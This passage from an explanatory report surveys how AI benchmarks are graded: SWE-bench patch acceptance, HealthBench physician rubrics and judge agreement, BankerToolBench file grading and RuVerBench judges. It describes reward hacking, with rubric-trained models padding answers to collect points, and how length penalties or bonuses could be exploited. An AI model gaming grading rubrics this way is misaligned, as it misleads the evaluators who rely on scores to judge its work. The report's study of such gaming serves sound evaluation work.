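| A maintainer would merge it, after adjustment | about 33% |

On these averages, maintainers would reject about 60% of test-passing patches before the adjustment and about 42% after it. In its summary, METR describes the adjusted share as roughly half.

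The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as they rejected merged human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. It also relies heavily on a sample of only 47 human patches. The long-run acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty, so they make the size of the gap look more certain than it is.

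The gap also varied from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the study can't show whether pytest has stricter standards or just had a stricter reviewer. Having two people review the same patches would have helped answer this, but even for scikit-learn, which had two reviewers, METR divided the patches between them.

### What counts as a false acceptance

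METR asked maintainers for the main reason they rejected each patch. Some patches didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A patch that passes the tests without fixing the problem is clearly a false acceptance. Whether a working but badly written patch also counts as one depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The tests may correctly show that the bug is gone, but the score will mislead a reader who takes it as the share of issues an agent could handle for a real project.

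METR says that better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems, so it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The study covered three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models. METR also found signs that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but considers this evidence weak because the result depends on which models the comparison includes.

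*SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) found a similar gap without new human verdicts. The benchmark turns comments from real code reviews into constraints and tests separately whether a patch works and whether it satisfies them. Of 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) broke the constraints. The tasks are synthetic, so this figure isn't directly comparable with METR's. Such tests remove the inconsistency between reviewers, but they can enforce only the objections that someone has written as code. Partly for this reason, FrontierCode, a newer coding benchmark, combines tests with other kinds of check.

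### One issue in 27, or 82 problems in 138?

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches on 27 issues, and they found valid patches on only one issue (3.7%). This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, where most of the flaws would cause tests to reject good patches, but the samples and questions were different.

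| | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 31 failed patches on 27 issues, from a pilot and a later check | 138 problems that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs |
| Question | Would a maintainer accept this patch, even though it failed? | Is there a material flaw in the tests or the description? |
| Result | Yes on 1 issue | Yes for 82 problems |

How each sample was drawn matters most. Suppose 82 of the 500 problems have tests that no agent can pass without inside knowledge, and the other 418 are sound. A model that solves half of the sound problems fails 209 of them plus the 82, so unfair tests cause 28% of its failures. If it solves 95% of the sound problems, it fails only 21 of them plus the 82, so unfair tests cause 80% of its failures. The five models in METR's study passed the tests on only about 58% of problems, so many of their failed patches would have been plainly wrong.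 OpenAI chose problems that o3 kept failing, which removed most of the failures caused by occasional mistakes.

The reviews' different questions widen the gap between their results. METR would count an issue only if the agent's patch was good enough to merge. OpenAI would count it if the issue's tests could reject some correct patch, even if the agent's own patch was wrong. METR's maintainers also turned down about a third of the merged human patches, so they probably turned down some AI patches that the tests had wrongly failed.

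The sample of 27 is also small. METR did not choose the issues at random, and even if it had, finding one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 18%. If the rate were 18% for all failed patches, METR's adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 13. So over-strict tests could account for a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### Checking every problem

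In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for over-strict tests across all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They gave each problem's issue and tests to two model judges from different companies and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a problem as over-strict only if both judges answered no.

They calibrated the judges against existing human verdicts, including those from OpenAI's 2024 screening. On held-out problems, the pair flagged 89% of those that human reviewers had found over-strict. It wrongly flagged 4% of those that both the human reviewers and nearly all leading agents had found fine. These were clear cases, so the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

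The judges flagged 23% of the benchmark, which is consistent with OpenAI's minimum of 16%. They flagged 85% of the problems that none of the 30 best agents solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of these agents solved. An auditor could therefore report a rate of over-strict tests anywhere from 5% to 85%, depending on which problems they sampled.

Aggarwal and Hu then tested the flags by running code. In one flagged problem, a date field in Django, a web framework, crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the fixed field to return exactly "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't mention. A language model rewrote tests like this one to accept other reasonable results. The rewritten tests still had to fail on the old code and accept both the human fix and the agents' patches that had passed before. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the FAIL_TO_PASS tests, 61% now passed.

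Some of those patches may still be wrong, because looser tests also accept more incorrect patches. For comparison, the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these newly passing patches came from five problems, and in four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add between 33 and 60 problems to each leading agent's total, but Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit.

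### Loosening the test or completing the task

In pylint-4551, evaluators could loosen the test so that it checks the diagram and ignores the function's name. The agent could then choose its own design, but a carelessly rewritten test would accept bad patches. Evaluators could instead add the name `get_annotation` to the task, as SWE-bench Pro does. This keeps the test as strict as before but leaves the agent less to work out. It also requires someone to notice every missing detail, and the audit of SWE-bench Pro shows that people easily miss some.

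*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) automates part of that search with a program that lists every name, file path and exact text a test depends on, then checks whether the agent could have known it. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark that groups coding work into milestones, 25 of the 98 graded milestones had a test that needed a name or path the agent wasn't given and couldn't infer. Ding also removed single hidden names from the reference solutions. In 126 of 128 cases the tests no longer compiled, the same kind of failure as in the pylint example.

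Expert review finds subtler faults, but it takes far more labour. The 2024 screening took about 5,100 reviews, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828, and the engineers' part of the SWE-bench Pro audit took 1,430. Aggarwal and Hu's judges need only two model calls per problem, but their accuracy is known only because people had already labelled hundreds of problems.

Where a task comes from affects how much of this work it needs. Across four further benchmarks, Ding found hidden names or paths in a third or more of the tasks whose descriptions came from release notes or model-written summaries, but in almost none of the tasks that people had screened or written to match their tests. OpenAI now calls for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation, because tests from a pull request are meant to confirm one particular change, not to judge every possible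 solution.

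## HealthBench: doctors write the rubric and a model applies it

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025, uses rubrics to grade medical advice, because advice can't be run and tested like code. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and a model judge decides which criteria an answer meets. OpenAI also had physicians mark thousands of answers to see how well the judge agreed with them. Later analyses of those marks show that physicians often disagree with each other, which limits how precisely anyone can measure the judge's errors.

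HealthBench has 5,000 conversations between an AI model and a patient or clinician, and the model under test must answer the user's last message. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI generated some conversations synthetically and got others from people trying to make models fail. The 262 physicians who helped to build the benchmark had practised in 60 countries. Its rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria.

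### Scoring one answer

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something a good answer should do, and negative points penalise a fault. The judge considers one criterion at a time and marks it "met" or "not met". The score is then:

score = points for all the criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

Suppose a woman writes that her father takes warfarin, a blood thinner. He hit his head yesterday and now has a headache, and she asks whether he can take ibuprofen. The model tells her to avoid ibuprofen, because with warfarin it can cause bleeding. It adds that a headache is normal after a bump, so she needn't worry unless he becomes confused or vomits. An invented rubric might score this answer as follows:

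| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get him urgent medical care now | +10 | No | 0 |
| Advises against ibuprofen because of the warfarin | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Names warning signs of bleeding in the brain | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Suggests that the headache is probably harmless | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The answer earns 4 of 22 points, or 18%. If the judge wrongly marked the first criterion as met, the score would rise to 64%.

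Without the false reassurance, the answer would score 55% despite leaving out the most important advice. Weighted totals had the same weakness in the refund example. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reduces the problem by giving zero to any answer that contains a safety-critical error.

According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a re-implementation of the benchmark, an answer can score below zero, but the average over all conversations is kept between 0 and 100%. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy and 8% communication quality.

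### Testing the judge against physicians

OpenAI chose GPT-4.1 as the judge. To test it, physicians marked whether answers met 34 "consensus criteria", which cover important behaviours that recur across many conversations. They produced 60,896 labels on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. GPT-4.1 then marked the same cases.

Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of their labels. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". For "met", the F1 score is:

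F1 = 2 × (cases both mark "met") ÷ [2 × (cases both mark "met") + (cases only one marks "met")]

The F1 score for "not met" is calculated the same way, and macro F1 is the average of the two. The table applies macro F1 to two invented judges and 100 labels, of which the physicians marked 77 "met" and 23 "not met".

| | Always answers "met" | Tells good from bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark "met" | 77 | 66 |
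| Both mark "not met" | 0 | 13 |
| Only the judge marks "met" | 23 | 10 |
| Only the physician marks "met" | 0 | 11 |
| Simple agreement | 77% | 79% |
| F1 for "met" | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| F1 for "not met" | 0 | 0.55 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709, about the same as the second judge. Of the 23 criteria the physicians judged unmet, the second judge marks only 13 as unmet, so its specificity is 57% if the physicians are right. A judge with this macro F1 can therefore miss many unmet criteria, though GPT-4.1's errors may be distributed differently.

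The HealthBench paper puts agreement between physicians at roughly 55% to 75%, and agreement between the model and physicians in the same range. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a higher figure, with physicians unanimous in 77.5% of cases. The figures probably differ because the HealthBench paper's range refers to macro F1, which runs from 0.57 to 0.73 for physicians across the benchmark's themes.

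### What "as good as a physician" means

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that GPT-4.1's verdicts match those of doctors about as well as doctors match each other. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical language models, supports this with later figures. It compared each physician's labels with those of the other physicians on the same case and got a macro F1 of 0.672. Gemma-4-31B, a much newer judge than GPT-4.1, scored slightly higher, at 0.698.

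A model can agree with individual physicians more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge than they are. A judge that always gave the most popular verdict would do this, even where that verdict was wrong. The test measures only how often the judge and a physician agree on whether an answer meets a given criterion. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1 could treat patients or that the criteria are medically sound.

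The result also applies only to the 34 consensus criteria, which OpenAI selected because physicians agreed on their importance. The judge may be better or worse at applying the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations. Macro F1 doesn't weight criteria by their points, so a mistake on a 10-point criterion counts no more than a mistake on a 1-point one.

Two judges can have a similar macro F1 and still give different scores, because one may be consistently stricter. Gemma-4-31B scored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria than OpenAI had reported, but was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria for single conversations. Some of the 6.4-point difference may come from the settings used to generate the answers. Unless evaluators correct the totals for each judge's errors, they should follow the practice in *MeditronFO* and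 compare only scores from the same judge.

### Which judge is in use now

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-4.1 to apply the physicians' criteria because the original benchmark did. OpenAI reported HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but did not name the judge alongside the scores.

Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, unless the user chooses another. Its maintainers tested three small judges against the physicians' labels, found no significant difference and kept the old one. But the scores it gives often differ from those in the HealthBench paper:

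| Test set | Model | Original paper | GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 20.5% |
| HealthBench Hard | o1 | 8% | 18% |
| HealthBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 22% |
| HealthBench | GPT-4o | 32% | 32% |
| HealthBench | o3 | 60% | 50.5% |

HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. Low scores rose and high scores fell, as they would if the judge made more random mistakes. Such a judge marks weak answers as meeting some criteria they missed, and strong answers as missing some they met. On the consensus criteria, where models do well, o1's error rate rose from 8% to 20%.

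Some of these runs used only 250 conversations, but the standard errors are about 2 points, too small to explain the largest changes. Providers may have changed the models since 2025. The maintainers compared the three small judges only with each other, so their test couldn't show whether all three were worse than GPT-4.1.

### Why physicians disagree

The physicians who marked the answers disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which limits what calibration can achieve. Nearly all the cases (94.1%) had exactly two physicians. When two physicians disagree, any judge must contradict one of them, and there is no majority verdict to show whether the judge was right. Even an ideal judge could therefore match only about 89% of the labels.

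To find the source of the disagreement, Borgohain and Mariathas first examined the variation in physicians' labels of "met" or "not met". The criterion explained 15.8% of this variation, and differences in how strict the physicians were explained 2.4%. The remaining 81.8% was variation from case to case.

That last figure includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers. One answer may meet a criterion that another misses, even if every physician agrees about both. The other reported figures allow a rough estimate of each share. With yes-or-no labels, the variance caused by disagreement is half the rate at which two physicians disagree, or 0.22 ÷ 2 = 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for about 60% of the variation and real differences between answers on the same criterion for a little over 20%.

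Most of the explanations tested for the disagreement failed. No two medical specialties differed significantly. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. A model given the full text of the conversation, answer and criterion couldn't predict disagreement better than chance.

Physicians tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers, and to disagree about those in between. Where nearly all the labels were "met", physicians disagreed on only 1.9% of cases. This pattern is partly a result of how the researchers measured quality. They used the share of "met" labels, and an even split between "met" and "not met" is itself a disagreement. When the researchers measured quality for each case using only the other cases, the effect remained but explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement.

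Missing information also mattered. In a separate process, physicians had sorted many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement among physicians by 2.55. Real medical ambiguity had no measurable effect, although the data are consistent with a change in the odds of up to about 25%. This may be because physicians who know the evidence is mixed can still agree that a good answer should say so, whereas each may assume something different when a fact is missing.

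### What to rewrite

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child but doesn't mention the child's age or weight. The model replies with a general dose range, and the criterion is "Gives safe dosing advice". One physician assumes an older child and marks the criterion "met", while another assumes a baby and marks it "not met". Defining "safe" more precisely would help little, because they are assuming different patients.

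Adding the child's weight to the conversation would probably resolve this, but it would no longer test whether the model asks for the weight. HealthBench has 594 conversations meant to test whether models seek missing context, and physicians disagreed more on this theme than on any other (30% of cases). For these conversations, it makes more sense to change the criterion, for example to "Asks for the child's weight before giving a dose", which physicians can mark without guessing. When a conversation isn't meant to test whether the model asks questions, evaluators can supply the missing facts.

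Nobody has yet shown how much either change would help. Whether a conversation lacked context or was unclear explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain.

Borgohain and Mariathas doubt that better criteria would help much in general, because the choice of criterion explained at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the 34 criteria had already been selected for agreement, so few bad ones were left to stand out. Rewriting the criteria might also reduce disagreement on all of them by a similar amount, which a comparison between existing criteria can't measure.

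Evaluators could also send each disputed case to a third physician. In HealthBench's data this would take about 6,600 extra labels, compared with 29,511 to add a physician to every case. It would produce a majority verdict, which could still be wrong. Having some physicians mark the same case twice would also help, because nobody knows how often they would disagree with themselves. In an earlier study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked twice at the same borderline breast biopsies reached the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

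### The price of a rubric

Criteria written for a single case are precise, but writing them takes a lot of expert time. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) measured how much time it takes and tested whether a model could write the rubrics instead. They studied Hyperscribe, a tool that listens to medical appointments and updates the patient's record. The rubrics cover how faithfully Hyperscribe records the appointment, not whether the clinician made good decisions.

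Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 cases. A clinician compared three to five notes that the tool had produced, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote criteria. A model judge scored both notes three times with the new rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Like a reference solution, this check tests the rubric with a known good answer, but it also uses a known bad one. Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics that the clinicians created passed.

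OpenAI's o3 model also wrote one rubric for each case, but the researchers didn't put these through the same check. They then used all the rubrics to rank ten notes per case for each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of notes that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and a score of 0.4 means about 70% of pairs are in the same order.

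| | First four versions | Last three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians' rubrics | 0.47–0.57 | 0.38–0.43 |
| A clinician's and a model's rubric | 0.34–0.44 | 0.42–0.46 |

For the later versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. This is partly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other than before. The median note's score had risen from about 84% to 95%, and notes that are nearly all good are harder to rank.

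Shah and colleagues also attribute the result to better model-written rubrics. That explanation does not fit their method well, because o3 wrote only one rubric per case and they reused it for every version. The later notes probably differed in ways that happened to bring the rankings from the model's rubrics closer to those from clinicians' rubrics.

Each accepted rubric took a clinician 17.7 minutes on average, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. A model's rubric cost about two cents. At the clinicians' rate, one rubric for each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations would cost almost $150,000, and HealthBench's rubrics are typically longer. At two cents each, model-written rubrics are attractive for frequent routine tests, as the researchers suggest, with clinicians' rubrics to check them. But similar rankings don't prove that a model's rubric would catch the same dangerous omissions as a clinician's.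 Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study and employed several of the researchers. They tested only Hyperscribe.

Another way to save money is to reuse criteria instead of writing a rubric for every conversation. Yang and colleagues took HealthBench criteria from one theme, grouped similar ones, such as those about invented patient details and invented laboratory results, and reduced them to 29 general criteria. For each new question, a model selects the criteria that apply. However, a general criterion is less likely to mention the one fact that matters for a particular patient.

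OpenAI still relies on physicians for its own products. According to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, the physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and their feedback becomes new criteria.

### Longer answers collect more points

Suppose the woman whose father hit his head gets a much longer answer that covers every aspect of head injuries, warfarin and painkillers. That answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, and it loses points only for faults listed in the rubric. It would lose no points under the rubric above for recommending a dangerous dose of paracetamol.

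Training a model on rubric scores can encourage longer answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers to HealthBench questions grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters during training. In a related experiment, longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with meeting criteria that require something to be absent. These correlations don't prove that the rubrics caused the growth. Longer answers also carry more risk of error, because each additional claim could be wrong.

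OpenAI now adjusts its scores for length. As OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains, an answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On HealthBench, each 500 characters above that cost 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate:

adjusted score = original score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, so it lost 13.3 points. The adjustment turns the ranking almost upside down:

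| Model | Average length in characters | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

The penalty per 500 characters is 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard but 0.20 on the consensus criteria, where models already score about 95% and have little to gain from writing more. To set such a rate, evaluators need to know how much the score rises with length alone. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* estimated this for its own length adjustment by giving two models the same cases under three prompts that produced answers of different lengths.

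A single rate for a whole benchmark can't distinguish padding from useful detail. A long answer that explains a complicated drug schedule loses as many points as an equally long one that repeats itself. The bonus for short answers can also be exploited. Unless OpenAI caps it, an empty answer would score about 12 points on HealthBench and nearly 16 on HealthBench Hard. Evaluators should therefore test an empty answer, just as they should run a do-nothing agent on τ-bench.

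Developers can also tailor answers to the length penalty. OpenAI doesn't tell models about the penalty in their prompts, but the rate is public. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system whose developers worked with HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of tasks for clinicians, where the penalty is 1.47 points per 500 characters. They told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789. If the content stayed equally good, this raised the score by 4.7 points. They told the system to remove filler but never doses or warning signs, so users may have benefited too. In their tests, answers under 2,000 characters had scored worst because they left out things the rubrics required.

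OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring the progress of the best models. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the adjusted score on the original benchmark rose only from 57.7 to 58.3, while on HealthBench Professional it rose from 46.2 to 64.7. OpenAI believes the original is approaching a "noise ceiling", a level at which grading errors hide any further improvement. The flat scores could also mean that models have stopped improving at those conversations, but OpenAI reports that gains on HealthBench Professional have been much better at predicting gains on its other internal tests.

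## BankerToolBench: grading files against a rubric

Junior investment bankers hand in spreadsheets, slide decks and memos, rather than the text answers that HealthBench's judge can read in full. To grade these files, a judge has to open them, recompute figures and compare documents before it can apply a criterion. Its accuracy therefore depends partly on what the software around the model lets it inspect.

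*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 100 banking tasks, such as modelling a merger in Excel or preparing a pitch in PowerPoint. Each task took bankers five hours on average. Bankers also wrote the rubrics, which usually have more than 100 criteria, each worth 1, 3, 5 or 10 points. Scoring works as on HealthBench, but without negative points. An agent that does nothing scores 0 because it produces no files.

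GPT-5.4 did best of the nine models tested. It earned about 58% of the points, but only 2% of its attempts met every 10-point criterion. Twenty-one bankers rated work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and considered none of it ready to send.

### A spreadsheet full of frozen numbers

One task was to build a spreadsheet showing whether Datadog's earnings per share would rise or fall if it bought the software company PagerDuty. Bankers need such a spreadsheet to recalculate when they change the price or the financing. GPT-5.4 did the arithmetic in a Python script and wrote only the results into the spreadsheet. The script defined a function for inserting formulas but never used it. The attempt scored 22 out of 100.

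Suppose a criterion says that earnings per share must update when the number of shares changes. In this invented example, the combined company earns 300 million dollars and has 200 million shares:

| | Frozen spreadsheet | Working spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per share on screen | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| What the cell contains | `1.5` | `=B10/B12` |
| Result after raising the shares to 250 million | 1.50 | 1.20 |

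Software that converts a spreadsheet to text often keeps only the displayed values. A judge that sees only this text has the same evidence for both files, so it must get one of them wrong. If it accepts both because 1.50 is the right figure, it wrongly accepts the frozen spreadsheet. A judge with tools can read the formula, change the number of shares in a copy of the file and recalculate.

Experts can miss this flaw even with the files in front of them. Lau and colleagues asked bankers to choose the better of two agents' work, and many later acknowledged forgetting to check for formulas. Labelling each criterion separately makes this oversight less likely.

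### Comparing four judges

In November, *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges on 24 of the tasks, using one agent's attempt at each. Two bankers independently marked all 2,464 criteria after inspecting the original files. They agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements and corrected other mistakes. In the final labels, 66.3% of the criteria were marked as met.

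The researchers also tested the judges on 396 criteria from a private set of personal-assistant tasks, such as sending messages and booking appointments. The table shows how often each judge disagreed with the human labels when all the judges ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Costs are for grading all 24 tasks in each set once.

| Judge | What it works from | Banking errors | Banking cost | Assistant errors | Assistant cost |
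|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Original files and tools, choosing its own steps | 9.2% | $9.81 | 5.3% | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | $46.73 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | The transcript only | 11.1% | $80.92 | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, read in a planned series of steps | 18.5% | $53.25 | 19.8% | $12.12 |

Gandalf is the researchers' own judge. They work mainly at Handshake AI, the company behind BankerToolBench, so an independent comparison would be useful.

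On the banking tasks, access to the files improved accuracy less than the frozen spreadsheet might suggest. AutoRubric never opens a file, yet its error rate was only 1.9 points higher than Gandalf's. The transcript includes the code an agent used to create its files, so a judge that reads it carefully can often work out what they contain. Agent-as-a-Judge can open files but made twice as many errors as Gandalf, so a judge also needs to inspect the files well.

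Archipelago did much worse on the assistant tasks, where many criteria depend on whether an agent really sent a message or created an event. AutoRubric could find much of the evidence of these actions in the transcript.

The difference between Gandalf and Archipelago on the banking tasks also depends on the model used. With Gemini 3 Flash, it is small enough to be chance. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf's F1 score for "unmet" verdicts was 0.892 and Archipelago's was 0.765, largely because Archipelago rejected far more good work than it did with Gemini 3 Flash.

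Gandalf's cost is low on the banking tasks mostly because it marks about 51 criteria in one session and can reuse what it has already found. Archipelago and AutoRubric resend the evidence for every criterion. With GPT-5.4, AutoRubric cost $189 on a single task, and the researchers stopped the run. When they limited Gandalf to four criteria per session, its cost rose to $71.85, more than Archipelago's.

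### Nine capabilities and three principles

To find out what a judge must be able to do, Dücker and colleagues had a language model describe the checking each criterion required. They grouped similar descriptions and merged the groups into nine capabilities. For each capability, the table compares Gandalf's error rate with that of AutoRubric, which is given only the transcript.

| What the judge must do | Share of criteria | Gandalf's errors | AutoRubric's errors |
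|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute a figure from its inputs | 21.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| Inspect fonts, colours and layout | 16.5% | 16.1% | 17.0% |
| Compare a figure with its source | 16.2% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Confirm that required parts exist | 13.1% | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| Trace a value between sheets or files | 9.2% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Check titles and labels | 9.1% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| Check disclosures and the written argument | 5.2% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
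| Check dates and their order | 5.0% | 7.0% | 11.1% |
| Check accounting conventions | 4.6% | 10.9% | 16.2% |

Gandalf's advantage is clearest where the judge has to recompute something or check accounting and dates. It has no advantage in tracing values between files, which was difficult for all four judges.

The researchers derive three design principles from these capabilities. The judge should choose its own steps for each criterion, because nobody can predict which files it will need. It should work in the agent's environment, with the same files and tools, but be unable to change the original work. It should also receive written guidance on professional conventions that the criteria leave out, such as when a cost should appear as a negative number.

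The experiments support some of these principles more than others. Gandalf's F1 score was between 0.873 and 0.881 without the guidance, without the tools for looking up market data and company filings, and without both, so neither had a clear effect on the score. Gandalf had less need for the tools because the agent being graded had usually saved the data it looked up, and many criteria already stated the expected figure. Guidance made Gandalf stricter, so it caught more bad work but also rejected more good work. The experiments didn't include a version of Gandalf that couldn't open files or choose its own steps.

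Like Gandalf, the RewardKit judge opens the files and chooses its own steps. With GPT-5.4-Mini and no banking guidance, it reached an F1 score of 0.885 for $8.48, while Gandalf with the guidance reached 0.883 for $14.00. This shared approach therefore seems to matter more than anything specific to Gandalf.

### Similar F1, different scores

As on HealthBench, judges with a similar F1 can differ in strictness. These rates for two versions of Gandalf follow from the researchers' error counts on the banking tasks:

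| Model inside Gandalf | F1 for "unmet" | Sensitivity | Specificity | Criteria marked "met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 93% | 86% | 66% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | 84% | 97% | 56% |

The bankers marked 66% of the criteria as met. Gemini 3 Flash gets this total right only because its errors cancel out, which might not happen on better or worse work. Switching from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-6.1-Sol would lower the share of criteria marked as met by ten points, even though the agents' work hadn't changed.

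Requiring work to pass every critical criterion multiplies false rejections, as in the refund example. With 20 such criteria and independent errors, a judge with 93% sensitivity would pass flawless work only about a quarter of the time. Some of the 98% of GPT-5.4's attempts that failed this rule may therefore have been rejected by mistake. The bankers' own ratings, which didn't use the rubrics, are better evidence that the work wasn't ready.

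### Judging long reports and coding transcripts

Many evaluators still give a judge text and no tools. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) introduced RuVerBench to test such judges. It has 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for transcripts of coding agents. The reports average about 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the transcripts about 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled every criterion, agreed on 90.4% and rechecked the rest.

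Each error rate below is the average of two rates: the share of met criteria that a judge rejects and the share of unmet criteria that it accepts. Like macro F1, this average gives met and unmet criteria equal weight, which matters because 83% of the coding criteria are met.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.3% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 10.6% |
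| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.8% | 15.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.1% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.2% | 26.0% |
| Average of the two human groups | 5.5% | 9.5% |

The best models come close to the human groups, but the comparison favours the humans because their shared mistakes became the official labels. If both groups misjudged a criterion, a model that judged it correctly would lose credit.

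Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of error. Judges sometimes accepted work that met only part of a criterion. One criterion required an agent to read a file before editing it, but Gemini accepted an edit by an agent that hadn't read the file, because the agent had just created it. Judges also added requirements of their own. Claude rejected an answer that described the right filter for copied code because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary precaution.

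### Changing the prompt and batching the criteria

The researchers then tried different prompts on six of the models, using a fifth of the criteria. A strict prompt required the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence. On coding transcripts, this raised the balanced accuracy (100% minus the error rate above) of the two weakest models, Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5. The researchers conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording. But the same prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, by 9.2 points. Evaluators should therefore test a new prompt against human labels whatever model they use. On research reports, no prompt changed the result by more than 4 points.

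Marking several criteria in one call saves money because the judge processes the long text only once. On research reports, marking four criteria per call changed accuracy by less than 2 points. On coding transcripts, marking five per call lowered accuracy by 19.7 points for Kimi K2.6 and 35.4 points for GLM-5.1. If GLM-5.1 started near the 80.8% it scored on the full set, its accuracy fell to about 45%, which is no better than random guessing.

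The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. A fifth of the coding criteria is about 170. Perhaps 30 of those are unmet, spread over four equally weighted categories, so one changed verdict in the smallest category could move the overall score by about 4 points.

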